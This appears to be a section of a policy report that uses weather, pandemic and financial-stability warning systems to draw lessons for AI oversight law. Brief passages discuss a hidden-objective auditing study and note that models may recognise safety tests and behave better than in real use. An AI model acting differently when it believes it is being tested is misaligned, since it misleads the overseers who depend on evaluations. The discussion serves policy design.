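Survey research has found a weaker and more confusing pattern. Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed about 800 people. Those in counties with a higher actual false alarm ratio were less likely to have taken protective action, which supports Simmons and Sutter. Yet people's own estimates of the ratio were unrelated to the actual ratio and did not predict whether they took protective action. If residents don't know that their county has many false alarms, it is hard to see how distrust could explain their failure to act.

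*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states. Neither the county's false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took shelter, and residents thought warnings were more accurate than they are. People who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, slightly more likely to act. But these findings depend on what people remember or say they would do, and people may overstate their willingness to take shelter.

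In an experiment reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015), participants repeatedly decided whether to pay for salting roads, using advice that varied in how often it was wrong. Very frequent false alarms reduced their trust and compliance, but a modest reduction in false alarms made little difference. Giving them the probability of frost helped more.

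The studies suggest that false alarms have a real effect at high levels, but that it is probably too small to justify missing many events. An agency worried about its credibility would do better to state a probability with each warning than to withhold warnings in doubtful cases. The studies concern a hazard that people in those states know well, and false alarms about something nobody has experienced could be more damaging.

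### The influenza alarms of 1976 and 2009

The response to a false alarm about health can do harm. In February 1976 a young soldier died at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, from an influenza virus resembling the one scientists then associated with the 1918 pandemic. Tests suggested that about 230 soldiers had caught it. In March the head of the CDC recommended vaccinating the whole country, President Ford agreed, and Congress provided about $135 million. Vaccination began in October and reached more than 40 million people.

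The virus never spread beyond the base. The vaccine appeared to cause about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated. The government stopped the campaign in December, and the head of the CDC soon lost his job.

The decision in March was easier to defend than its reputation suggests. *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), Neustadt and Fineberg's review for the next administration, found that experts had privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. Even a 2% chance of a pandemic that would kill 100,000 Americans means 2,000 expected deaths, and a vaccine takes months to make. The review's main criticism was that officials had treated making the vaccine and injecting it as one decision. Making it cost money, but injecting it put healthy people at risk, so a higher probability of a pandemic was needed to justify injections. By October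 that probability had fallen because nobody had found the virus spreading anywhere, but officials had set no date for reviewing the decision.

The 2009 pandemic warning may have been a different kind of error. WHO declared an international emergency over a new H1N1 influenza virus in April and a full pandemic on 11 June. The virus did spread around the world, but most people recovered easily. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths. Governments had bought large amounts of vaccine and were left with much of it. France ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated fewer than one person in ten.

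Critics accused WHO of exaggerating the pandemic threat. In 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights body with members from national parliaments, complained of wasted public money and unjustified fear. The medical journal *BMJ* reported that vaccine makers had paid some of the experts who helped write WHO's pandemic guidance. WHO had also kept the names of its emergency committee members secret, which made suspicions of industry influence hard to dispel.

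An independent review committee chaired by Harvey Fineberg, who had also examined the 1976 campaign, reported in 2011. It found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced the decision, but it criticised the secrecy and WHO's definition of a pandemic, which depended on how widely a virus had spread and not on how ill it made people. Dawood and colleagues (2012) later estimated that there were roughly 150,000 to 575,000 deaths in the first year, far more than the laboratory-confirmed count.

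The 2009 declaration was therefore correct as a warning about spread, but a false alarm if judged as a warning of the catastrophe that many people understood "pandemic" to mean. Rating likelihood and impact separately, as the Met Office does, would avoid some of this confusion.

### Warnings about AI share prices

A financial warning is harder to score than a tornado warning because it seldom has a date and may affect whether the event happens. Boarding up windows doesn't weaken a storm, but a bank that takes a warning seriously can raise capital and prevent its own failure, which makes the warning look needless. A warning can also look accurate because it frightened investors into selling and so helped cause the failure it predicted.

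On 8 October 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said the risk of a sharp market correction had increased. It described share prices as stretched, particularly those of technology companies focused on AI. It also noted that the five largest companies made up close to 30% of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The same day, the head of the International Monetary Fund compared valuations with those of the internet boom 25 years earlier. The committee repeated its concern in December, and the Fund repeated its own in January 2026.

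Prices kept rising for much of the following year, then fell sharply. On 5 November 2026 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% to 24,315, about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). On 4 December it was at 24,187, Xinhua reported in *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...* (2026).

Whether the first warning counts as a hit, with a lead time of 13 months, depends on the test. The committee was right if the test is a drop of at least 10% from a peak within 18 months. But the Nasdaq had closed at about 23,000 on the day of the warning, and an investor who sold everything that afternoon would have missed a rise of roughly a fifth to the peak. Even after the fall, the index was about 5% higher than on the day of the warning. So if the test is whether shares became cheaper than they were that day,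 the committee was still wrong in early December. The committee had named neither a size nor a date, so its statement doesn't settle which test is fair.

The committee's job is to protect the financial system, not to advise investors, so the event that matters is a fall in share prices that stops banks lending or forces funds into a fire sale. If the warning worked, lenders would have prepared for a correction, and a fall in share prices would do little other damage. To credit the committee with that, an assessor would need to know what lenders would have done without the warning.

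Supervisors could make such warnings easier to judge by attaching a probability, for example a 30% chance that an index will fall by a fifth within a year. One such forecast proves little, but forty would show whether events given a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time. Because a central bank's forecast could itself move the market, a committee could record its forecasts privately and publish them two years later.

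### What an AI warner could be scored on

The cost-loss rule is easier to apply to AI than the scores are. Under it, an AI safety institute should use a different threshold for each action it requests. Asking laboratories that sell genetic material to check certain orders more carefully costs little. If the extra checks cost $1 million and would prevent $10 billion of harm, they are worthwhile when the probability of that harm is above one in 10,000. Withdrawing a model that hospitals and businesses depend on costs far more, so the threshold should be higher. Making a vaccine and injecting it differ in the same way. An AI law could require the institute to state in every warning which action the evidence supports.

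Scoring the institute on its forecasts of catastrophes themselves would be almost useless. Suppose one institute puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% if the first is right and about 99% if the second is. Ten years without one would therefore hardly help anyone decide between them, although by the cost-loss rule the first should be asking for ten times as much spending on protection.

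The institute could instead make dated forecasts of steps that would have to come before a catastrophe, or make one more likely:

- by 30 June, a model that anyone can download will pass the institute's threshold for help with biological weapons;
- within 30 days of a named model's release, outside testers will get past its safeguards against cyberattacks;
- by the end of the year, at least one frontier developer will report the theft of a model's weights.

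Each forecast would include a probability, and an outside panel could grade the forecasts with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Somebody who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time, so an institute that can't average below 0.25 does no better than that. On questions where simple trends work well, it should also have to beat a forecast that just extends the trend.

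The panel should write most of the questions. If the institute wrote them, it could improve its average by choosing questions with nearly certain answers.

A second method would test detection directly. Trusted researchers could train a model with a hidden dangerous ability, mix it with ordinary models and see whether the institute finds it. Because the researchers know which models have the ability, this would give the true probability of detection and false alarm ratio within weeks. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a small version run at Anthropic, in which three of four teams found the hidden aim that researchers had trained into a model. However, planted faults may be easier to find than those that arise by accident.

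Neither method would measure how often a dangerous ability leads to real harm, which is what a hospital or a minister most wants to know. An institute could forecast every capability correctly and still misjudge the danger, for instance because criminals lack the patience or equipment to cause harm. The scores would also omit any danger nobody thought to write a question about.

They also would not show whether the warnings helped. Weather services have not solved this problem either, even with thousands of events to study. Bewley and colleagues urged NOAA to develop measures based on lives and property lost, but NOAA agreed only in part, replying that fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anybody. Deaths also vary for reasons unrelated to forecasting. The National Weather Service counted 1,796 tornadoes in 2024, the second-highest total on record, but 54 deaths, below the 20-year average of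 78. An AI institute would have even less data and might have to measure more limited results, such as how many companies fixed a fault within a week of being told about it.

Legislators should be careful about turning any of these scores into a target. The tornado forecasters met the goal for false alarms and missed the other two. An AI institute under pressure from developers would have an even stronger reason to do the same, because a company harmed by a false alarm will complain at once, while a missed danger may go unnoticed for years. If a law limits false alarms, it should also set a minimum for detection and require the institute to publish the cost and loss figures it used to derive both.

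## Getting the evidence a warning needs

An agency can warn only of dangers it knows about, however strict its duty to warn and however well chosen the trigger. The people who hold the decisive facts are often the ones a warning would hurt. Weather services mostly avoid this problem, but health and financial bodies face it, so the laws that get them their evidence are more useful to someone drafting an AI law.

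### Weather services have their own instruments

Forecasters don't need anyone's permission to observe a thunderstorm, because nobody owns it. In the United States, the National Weather Service and two other federal agencies operate about 160 Doppler radars, and several hundred thousand trained volunteers report hail, flooding and funnel clouds. National weather services exchange data with each other to track weather that is still over another country. A 2021 World Meteorological Organization policy obliges members to share core observations free of charge, and they have good reason to comply because each needs its neighbours' measurements for its own forecasts.

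When a weather service has too little evidence, it has usually lost staff or equipment, as may have happened before the Kansas City tornadoes of April 2026. More money can fix that, but it helps much less when the evidence belongs to a government or company that would rather not share it.

### What governments must tell WHO

WHO can't examine patients in a country without its government's consent, so it depends on governments to report outbreaks that may reduce their tourism and exports. To report promptly, a government must be both able to detect an outbreak and willing to tell other countries about it, as *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (2024) points out.

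Article 6 of WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)* sets the 24-hour deadline for notifying WHO, which starts only after national officials have assessed the event. It also requires a government to keep sending details as it learns them, such as laboratory results and the number of deaths. Officials have up to 48 hours to assess an urgent event, according to the Independent Panel's *COVID-19* (2021), a review that WHO's member states requested. A government that follows every rule can therefore take three days to notify WHO, and if local officials hold back a report, weeks can pass before the 48 hours begin.

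Articles 9 and 10 give WHO another route when a government stays silent:

1. WHO may take account of reports from other sources, such as a newspaper or a doctor.
2. Before acting on such a report, WHO must consult the government concerned and try to get it to verify the event.
3. The government has 24 hours to reply and to send whatever information it has.
4. If the event may be an international emergency, WHO must offer to help assess it.
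5. If the government declines and the risk is large enough, WHO "should" tell other governments what it knows.

The last step used to read "may" instead of "should", as the marked-up text in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) shows. "Should" is firmer, but it still leaves WHO free to say nothing. The amended Regulations apply to 182 of the 196 countries party to the Regulations, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations* page.

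Article 9 also requires governments to report health risks in other countries. A government that finds evidence of such a risk, in sick travellers or contaminated goods crossing a border, must tell WHO within 24 hours as far as practicable. WHO can therefore learn of an outbreak from other countries even if the government where it started hides it.

Article 11 obliges WHO to give other governments, in confidence and as soon as possible, the information they need to respond to a risk. The same article limits how WHO can share official notifications, but those limits don't cover reports from unofficial sources. WHO may therefore be able to circulate a newspaper story, after consulting the government, sooner than the official notification that confirms it. The limits exist because a government that notified WHO promptly and saw the news spread at once might wait longer next time.

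### The European Union's faster alert

Within the European Union, an alert goes to all the member states at once, without a central body first deciding whether they need to know. Regulation 2022/2371, on serious cross-border threats to health, obliges national authorities or the European Commission to enter an alert in a shared system when a threat meets three conditions. The threat must be unusual, harmful, fast-growing or too much for national services to handle. It must affect, or be able to affect, more than one member state, and it must require, or possibly require, a coordinated response. When a government notifies WHO of such a threat, it must alert its European partners at the same time.

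The 2022 regulation's alert article sets no deadline in hours, but *Alert notifications in the EWRS*, an article of a 2017 Commission decision, sets a limit of 24 hours from when a government first becomes aware of the threat. Governments may not delay an alert because details are missing. The decision was made under an earlier law, which the 2022 regulation repealed. The regulation treats references to that law as references to itself, so the limit probably still applies. Britain also measures the time limit for its own public health agencies from first awareness, according to the UK government's *UK Focal Point communications protocol on serious cross-border threats to health*.

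If the clock starts when officials become aware, they lose much of the benefit of putting off an assessment. They can still dispute when they became aware, but emails and laboratory records will often settle that, whereas an assessment that nobody began leaves no record.

### The first month of COVID-19

COVID-19 tested both the official and the unofficial routes to WHO. The dates below come from the Independent Panel's chronology.

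| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 December 2019 | Doctors in Wuhan send a sample from a pneumonia patient to a private laboratory |
| 30 December | The city's health commission sends hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown origin |
| 31 December | WHO learns of the outbreak |
| 2 January 2020 | The Wuhan Institute of Virology sequences almost the whole genome of the virus |
| 3 January | WHO requests verification under Article 10, and Chinese officials describe 44 cases |
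| 5 January | WHO alerts all governments |
| 11 January | A complete genome becomes public |
| 13 January | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | Chinese experts confirm on television that the disease spreads between people, and WHO's first mission to Wuhan begins |
| 22–23 January | WHO's emergency committee meets and is split |
| 30 January | WHO's Director-General declares an international emergency, with 98 cases in 18 countries outside China |

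The hospital notices leaked online the day the commission issued them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*. WHO heard of the outbreak the next day in three ways, none of them a notification from China's government. Health officials in Taiwan wrote to ask about the media reports, an open website for disease reports carried a machine translation of a Chinese news story, and WHO's office in China saw a public bulletin from the Wuhan commission. WHO later revised its chronology to make clear that its office in China had raised the alarm, according to an AFP report in Dawn.

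WHO could learn from news stories that an outbreak existed, but not how easily the disease spread between people. The best evidence on that was in Wuhan's hospitals, which WHO staff needed permission to visit. They reached an agreement with the Chinese authorities on 15 January and arrived on the 20th, almost three weeks after WHO first heard of the outbreak. The first genome was also published nine days after a near-complete one was first sequenced, which delayed the design of tests elsewhere.

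The Independent Panel praised the doctors who spotted the cluster but found the formal procedures "much too slow". It concluded that the Health Regulations, with their step-by-step verification and confidentiality, "serve to constrain rather than facilitate rapid action". The Panel thought the outbreak probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, eight days before the declaration. WHO had mentioned that the virus might spread between people, but the Panel thought it could have told governments to assume that it did until evidence showed otherwise. The Panel also found that health officials at every level saw only disadvantages in drawing attention to an outbreak.

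The Panel recommended that WHO be free to publish information on dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval, and that its experts get access to outbreak sites at short notice. The Panel believed that its full set of reforms would have stopped the pandemic, but the chronology alone makes that hard to accept. Every government had an alert by 5 January, and faster evidence from Wuhan would have made them certain perhaps two weeks sooner. Many failed to use the weeks they had after the declaration.

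Governments have adopted little of this. In *No Time to Gamble*, the Panel's former co-chairs, Clark and Johnson Sirleaf (2024), called their recommendations "a package only partly opened". The 2024 amendments gave WHO no right to enter a country, and WHO must still consult the affected government before it shares information.

### Asking for a bank's data

The European Systemic Risk Board can't inspect a bank or demand its accounts. Article 15 of the European Union's regulation sends it to other public bodies, in a fixed order:

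1. It must first take account of existing official statistics.
2. It may then ask the three European supervisory authorities, which normally supply totals that don't identify any firm.
3. If the information is missing or late, it may ask central banks, national supervisors and national statistics offices.
4. If it still has no answer, it may ask the member state.

The Board must do more to get data on a single firm. It must write a reasoned request that explains why the firm matters to the financial system and why the Board needs the data in current market conditions. For supervisory data, it must first consult the relevant European supervisory authority, which sends the request back for more justification if it finds it unjustified or disproportionate. The authority can delay the request this way but cannot block it, because once the Board has replied, whoever holds the data must hand it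 over, provided they have legal access to it.

This procedure spares banks from sending the same figures to several offices and keeps sensitive data in fewer hands. But it works only if some authority already has the data and the Board knows which firm to ask about. A large risk can meet neither condition, as happened with Archegos, an American firm that managed one family's money. Archegos borrowed from several banks to bet on the same few shares, and each bank saw mainly its own part of the bet. When the firm collapsed in March 2021, the banks lost about $10 billion in total. National totals would hardly have shown the danger, and a regulator would have had to suspect the firm before writing a reasoned request.

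The US Office of Financial Research is a Treasury office that supplies data to the Financial Stability Oversight Council. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, its Director can subpoena data from a financial company, but must first make a written finding that the Office needs the data for its work and has coordinated with the company's main regulator. If the company refuses, a federal district court can enforce the subpoena.

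The American office also has to try other sources first. Under the statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, it must coordinate with the regulators and use their information whenever possible before it requires a report from a regulated company. But it doesn't need the regulators' consent, and if they have nothing, it can go to the company. For a drafter, the power to do so is the main difference between the two laws.

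### What AI developers know and governments don't

An AI developer trains a model in data centres it controls, tests it before anyone else can and keeps the records of how people use it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity" in the industry, including about safety practices and testing before release. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* explains that California's SB 53 relies on companies, which hold much of the expertise, to disclose evidence that the government can then check. Checking the evidence is harder than disclosing it, because an official who has only the company's account has little to compare it with.

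Outsiders can learn a good deal about a released model by using it, but they can't see a model that a company uses only internally, or the near misses in the company's logs. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) report in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, had more than 2,000 entries by 2024, but that these covered harm deployed systems had already caused. Like the disease website that alerted WHO, such a database can reveal a problem after people have been harmed, but it can't reveal a danger that is still hidden inside a company.

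Government testing supplies some of the missing evidence, but in Britain and the United States it depends on the developer's consent. A developer that can refuse access can also bargain over which version the testers see, how long they have it and which safeguards are switched off. The European Commission is in a stronger position because it can now demand access.

Even with good access, an institute may get misleading test results, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Some models have written during safety tests that they thought they were being tested. An institute that relies on tests alone could miss a danger that shows up in a developer's records of real use.

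### Compulsory notification

Compulsory notification is the easiest of these tools to transfer, and state incident-reporting laws have begun to apply it to AI. The European health rule would be a better model than California's law, which counts the reporting deadline from the discovery of an incident. An AI law could instead count it from when anyone responsible for safety at the company becomes aware of the danger, and require a first report even if many facts are missing.

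The duty that Article 9 places on other countries would also be worth copying. Cloud companies that host a model, outside testers and large business customers may all see signs of trouble. If they too had to report within 24 hours, a developer that kept quiet would risk the institute finding out from its cloud company. The duty should cover only serious signs, because useful reports would be hard to find if cloud companies reported every unusual burst of traffic.

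A duty to report incidents works only if someone is looking for them. A developer that doesn't monitor its internal models will have few incidents to report, so its record will look better than a careful rival's. The International Health Regulations address the same problem by requiring governments to maintain the capacity to detect outbreaks. An AI law would likewise have to require developers to monitor their most capable models and keep the logs for a fixed period, perhaps a year.

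Developers also need a reason to report early. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional mistake to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty for it, with exceptions for crimes and accidents. An AI law could similarly reduce the penalty for a fault that a developer reports in time, while keeping the full penalty for concealment. A careless company could then escape too lightly by confessing quickly, so the reduction shouldn't apply to repeated faults.

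### Unofficial sources and whistleblowers

An AI institute should be free to use evidence from anyone, as WHO is. It would have an advantage over WHO because its staff could often check claims about released models directly. If a researcher posted a method for getting past a model's safeguards, the staff could try it the same day.

For claims about unreleased models, the institute would need a right to a reply from the developer within 24 hours, like the one in Article 10 of the Health Regulations. But it shouldn't have to consult the developer before taking any action. If a claim is credible and the danger urgent, a hospital or laboratory may need a provisional warning before the developer has agreed on an answer. If the developer doesn't reply, the law should require the institute to tell those at risk what it knows; the Health Regulations say only that this "should" happen. The institute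 would also have to state which claims it had confirmed, because rivals and pranksters will send in false reports.

Employees are the most valuable unofficial source, since they can know about a model that no outsider has used. They also take the greatest risk. On 30 December 2019 the Wuhan eye doctor Li Wenliang was among the medical workers who warned colleagues in online chats, and the police reprimanded him within days. Bommasani and colleagues recommend clear protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith.

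SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a serious danger to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority. An engineer on another team who sees the same evidence gets no protection from that part of the law. A warning law should cover everyone who works for a developer, including contractors, and let them report directly to the institute. An employee may misread an experiment or have a grudge, so the institute should investigate before warning the public, but it should still receive the report.

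### Information orders

An institute can use a tip to decide where to look, but it often needs the developer's records to check whether the tip is true. To get them, it needs an information order, a legal demand like the Office of Financial Research's subpoena. The Systemic Risk Board's procedure would be a poor model because it relies on supervisors already collecting the data, and in most countries nobody regularly collects comparable data on AI developers. An institute that had to ask every other public body first would probably spend weeks confirming that none of them had the information.

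The written finding is worth keeping because it would require the director to state which danger the order concerned and why the institute needed the material. This would discourage speculative requests and give a court something to review. Orders should cover test results, internal incident reports and records of real use, with users' names removed where possible. They should also cover access to the model itself, including a version without its usual safeguards, because the developer's documents may leave out whatever its staff never tested. Kolt and colleagues note that aviation regulators can already carry out sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology.

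Court enforcement could be too slow for a warning. If a developer contests an order for two months, the material it hands over may concern a model it has already replaced. The law could require the company to preserve the material as soon as the order arrives and, in an emergency, give a judge 48 hours to hear any objection. Removing the hearing would be faster, but American courts generally expect a company to have a chance to object before it faces a penalty.

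The institute would also become an attractive target for thieves. Kolt and colleagues put information security first among the qualities a government recipient needs. Inspectors could reduce the risk by examining model weights and the most dangerous test results on the developer's premises and taking away only their findings.

Evidence from one developer may show that others have the same fault, so the institute needs a rule for sharing it. Kolt and colleagues propose that only developers that contribute safety information should receive it. That makes sense in a voluntary scheme because it discourages free-riding, but Article 11 is a better guide where the law compels developers to report. The institute would then have to tell every developer whose model might share the fault, in confidence and without revealing trade secrets. This would include developers that had reported nothing, because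 withholding the information would mostly harm their users.

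## Making those who are warned respond

In June 2009, after the banking crisis, Parliament had just made the Bank of England responsible for financial stability. Its governor, Mervyn King (2009), told an audience of bankers that the Bank's only powers for the job were its voice and a new authority to wind up failing banks. He compared it to a church whose congregation "attends weddings and burials but ignores the sermons in between". King doubted that warnings would work on people who would have to give up something highly profitable to heed them.

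The cost-loss rule helps to explain why. A shopkeeper who ignores a flood warning saves the price of the sandbags but may lose the stock. But a bank that understands a warning about risky lending may still have little reason to act, because ignoring it lets the bank keep the profits while the boom lasts, and much of the eventual loss falls on taxpayers and on people who lose their jobs.

Parliament responded in part by no longer relying on warnings. In 2012 it created the Financial Policy Committee, which can order the bank regulators to use certain tools, including limits on mortgage lending. The committee can also make recommendations, and the regulators must either follow them or explain why they haven't.

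### Act or explain

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) can't give orders, so it depends on the softer of these two methods, act or explain. Articles 16 and 17 of the European Union's regulation set out the procedure:

1. The Board gives the addressee a timetable along with the recommendation.
2. The addressee reports its actions to the European Parliament, the Council, the Commission and the Board, and "shall substantiate any inaction".
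3. If the Board finds the response inadequate, it informs the addressee, the Parliament, the Council and the relevant European supervisors in confidence.
4. If the recommendation was public, the Parliament may invite the Board's Chair to present that finding, and the addressee may ask to take part in the discussion.

The regulation puts pressure on those who are warned by making them write down reasons that other officials will read and may criticize. It provides no fine for a bad explanation.

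None of these steps applies to a warning issued without a recommendation. The Board has the task of monitoring what happens after its warnings, but a finance ministry that receives one does not have to reply. Warnings are therefore easier for governments to ignore than recommendations, and they are also easier for the Board to adopt because they need a smaller majority.

Dutch mortgage policy illustrates what a duty to explain adds. In 2015 the Netherlands' financial stability committee recommended that the government reduce the largest permitted mortgage to 90% of a home's value. The finance ministry went no lower than 100%, and no law required it to follow the committee's advice or explain why it had not, as the ESRB (2019) noted. The ESRB then recommended a tighter limit itself, so the government had to give its reasons for not adopting one. It argued that a lower limit would shut out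 first-time buyers. The ESRB's assessors found this politically understandable but said it did not address the risk, and in both 2021 and 2023 they graded the inaction "insufficiently explained". The duty had produced a public argument that outsiders could judge, but Dutch buyers could still borrow the full price of a home.

### An American deadline and a Danish ladder

American law sets a firmer deadline. Section 120 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US law passed in response to the 2008 crisis, lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council recommend stricter standards for a risky financial activity. The regulator responsible must impose those standards, or similar ones that the Council accepts, or explain in writing within 90 days why it won't. The Council must report to Congress if the regulator doesn't carry out the recommendation. But before making a recommendation, the Council must consult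 the regulators, publish a proposal and invite comments, which makes the procedure too slow for an emergency.

The best-known use of section 120 is a recommendation that the Council never completed. Investors had fled from money market funds in 2008, and in August 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) dropped a plan to make the funds safer because its chair lacked the votes. That November the Council proposed a section 120 recommendation on money market funds. The SEC resumed work on reforms and adopted its own rules in 2014, probably in part because it might otherwise have had to explain itself to Congress. The rules did not prevent another run on some of these funds in March 2020.

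Denmark's Systemic Risk Council has three kinds of message, and its rules attach a different duty to each.

| Message | When the council uses it | What the recipient must do |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A risk may be building up and needs watching | Nothing |
| Warning | There are clear signs that a risk is building up | Report within three months on its response, including any new assessments or measures |
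| Recommendation | The council has a specific measure to propose | Act on it, or justify not doing so within three months |

The council can shorten the three-month period in special cases. It must evaluate whether each response to a warning or recommendation is adequate. If the recipient rejects a published recommendation, the council must publish an assessment of how the refusal may affect the financial system.

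The Danish warning fills the gap in the European regulation. It suits a body that has found a danger but doesn't know the remedy, because the recipient has to look for one and report back. The observation is also useful because it lets the council mention an early worry without obliging a ministry to write a report about it. Any message to the government must include a statement by the ministries' representatives, which works in the government's favour because readers see the official reply in the same document as the criticism.

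### Finland's six years

In November 2016 the ESRB published warnings to eight governments about their housing markets: Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Most of them then took some action, such as making banks hold more capital. By 2019, however, the ESRB judged that all of them except Austria and the United Kingdom still had risks that their policies did not address.

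Finland is a good test because its central bank agreed with the warning. The Bank of Finland Bulletin's *Finland alerted to household debt* put household debt at more than 125% of annual disposable income. Officials could cap a mortgage relative to the home's value but had no legal power to cap it relative to the borrower's income. The Bank of Finland had been asking for wider powers for some time, so it didn't need to be persuaded of the evidence.

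In 2018 Finland used its existing powers to lower the maximum mortgage for most buyers, though not first-time buyers, from 90% to 85% of the collateral. Household debt still rose slightly faster than income, partly because people were borrowing through housing companies, which take out loans that their shareholders repay. In June 2019 the Board followed its warning with a recommendation that Finland pass a law allowing binding limits based on income and apply non-binding ones in the meantime.

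The grades Finland then received are hard to reconcile with what it did. The ESRB's *Country-specific Recommendations of the European Systemic Risk Board of 27 June 2019* (2021) rated Finland "largely compliant", although the financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, had only urged lenders to show restraint. According to FIN-FSA's *The European Systemic Risk Board issues warnings and recommendations to EU countries*, a second assessment in February 2022 lowered the grade to "partially compliant", mainly because Finnish law still had no income-based limits.

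In January 2023, more than six years after the warning, a non-binding limit took effect. Under it, a borrower's total loan payments should not exceed 60% of net income, calculated as if interest were at least 6% and the loans ran for no more than 25 years. Lenders may exceed the limit for 15% of their new housing loans by value. The 60% figure was the main new element, since FIN-FSA had been recommending since 2010 that banks test borrowers at 6% over 25 years.

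The third assessment, the ESRB's *Country-specific Recommendations of the European Systemic Risk Board of 27 June 2019* (2023), rated Finland "fully compliant" even though the country still had no law allowing binding income limits. Because Finland could not activate such limits without the law, the assessors treated that item as impossible to assess and gave it a weight of zero. Finland therefore got a better grade than if the missing law had counted against it.

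In June 2025 FIN-FSA's *Macroprudential decision* reported that debt had since fallen relative to income as households borrowed less. Higher interest rates since 2022 probably contributed more to this than the 60% limit did.

### Full marks for doing nothing

The Board publishes its assessments, so readers can count how often governments acted and how often they explained. The counts below come from the first and third assessments of the 2019 recommendations and from the ESRB's *Country-specific Recommendations of the European Systemic Risk Board of 2 December 2021* (2024), which covers Germany and Austria.

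| Assessment | Countries | Items | Acted on | Not acted on but "sufficiently explained" | Countries "fully compliant" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 6 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| September 2023 | 6 | 18 | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| July 2024 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

In the first round, Denmark acted on one item out of four and was still graded "fully compliant". Many of the explanations for inaction were reasonable, since the pandemic had begun and tighter lending rules could have deepened the recession. But the grading method also helped, because a third of each item's mark was for reporting properly and acting in proportion to the risk. A country that explained its inaction well could therefore get the top grade. The ESRB acknowledged that housing risks had meanwhile kept growing in most of the six countries.

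The number of items acted on rose from 7 to 13, which suggests that asking governments the same questions repeatedly does some good. The comparison isn't exact, because some items were new and the end of the pandemic had removed governments' best excuse for not acting. Austria is a clearer success. In 2019 the Board thought Austria's guidance to lenders was enough, in 2021 it recommended binding limits, and by mid-2023 Austria had introduced them.

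Anyone copying this system should publish two grades instead of one, the first for whether the addressee acted and the second for whether its reasons for not acting were good. The assessors should also come from outside, because the Board's assessors grade colleagues who may grade them next time, even though they don't grade their own authorities.

When the Board issues only a warning, it has no responses to grade. On 22 September 2022 it adopted its first general warning about the whole EU financial system, citing the war in Ukraine, energy prices and inflation, and published it a week later. The warning urged banks, other financial firms and supervisors to prepare for several severe shocks at once. Before it was published, the price of British government bonds collapsed, and the Bank of England had to rescue pension funds' investment vehicles, many of them based in Ireland and Luxembourg.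 No addressee had to report what it did about the warning. EU banks came through the failure of Credit Suisse the following spring fairly well, but nobody can say whether the warning contributed to that.

### Japan's relay duties

A bank supervisor receives its warning directly, but a storm warning often passes through several offices before it reaches the people in danger. Japan's Meteorological Service Act imposes duties on those offices. The Japan Meteorological Agency must immediately pass its warnings to prefectures, the police, the main telephone companies and the public broadcaster, NHK, which must broadcast them at once. Prefectures must try to notify the mayors concerned, and mayors must try to inform residents.

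The act requires officials only to try to pass on ordinary warnings. For emergency warnings, prefectures must notify mayors immediately, and mayors must immediately take steps to inform the public. The weaker wording for ordinary warnings makes sense because they are common and a small town may have few staff on duty at night.

A warning sent through a local office can fail if nobody is there to receive it. On the evening of 15 October 2013, as a typhoon approached the island of Izu Oshima, officials in Tokyo faxed a landslide alert to the town hall. The staff had gone home and did not notice it for about six hours. The mayor was away, and the town ordered no evacuation. Landslides before dawn left 39 people dead or missing. The round-the-clock contact offices under the International Health Regulations are meant to prevent warnings from going unread in this way.

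The Japanese duties also apply only to communicating warnings. A mayor who forwards a warning promptly has complied with them, even if the town needed an evacuation order and did not get one.

### Valencia, 29 October 2024

In Spain, the national weather agency AEMET warns of dangerous weather, but regional governments run civil protection and decide whether to send an alert to every phone in an area. In Valencia on 29 October 2024, the phone alert went out about twelve and a half hours after AEMET's warning.

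| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly after 7:30 | AEMET issues a red warning, its highest level, for rain in part of Valencia province |
| Around midday | The river authority reports high water in the Poyo ravine, and the regional emergency centre alerts towns along it |
| About 13:00 | The regional president, Carlos Mazón, says the storm should weaken by about 18:00 |
| 16:13 | The river authority reports that the flow in the ravine has dropped to about 29 cubic metres per second |
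| 17:00 | The region's emergency committee meets |
| 18:43 | The river authority reports a flow of nearly 1,700 cubic metres per second |
| 20:11 | The regional government sends the first phone alert |
| 20:28 | Mazón arrives at the emergency committee |

By 20:11 the water was already in the towns south of the city. Some of these towns had seen little rain that day, so people there had no reason to expect a flood. The alert told people to avoid travelling in the province, but it did not tell them to go upstairs. About 230 people died in the province, many of them in ground-floor homes and garages.

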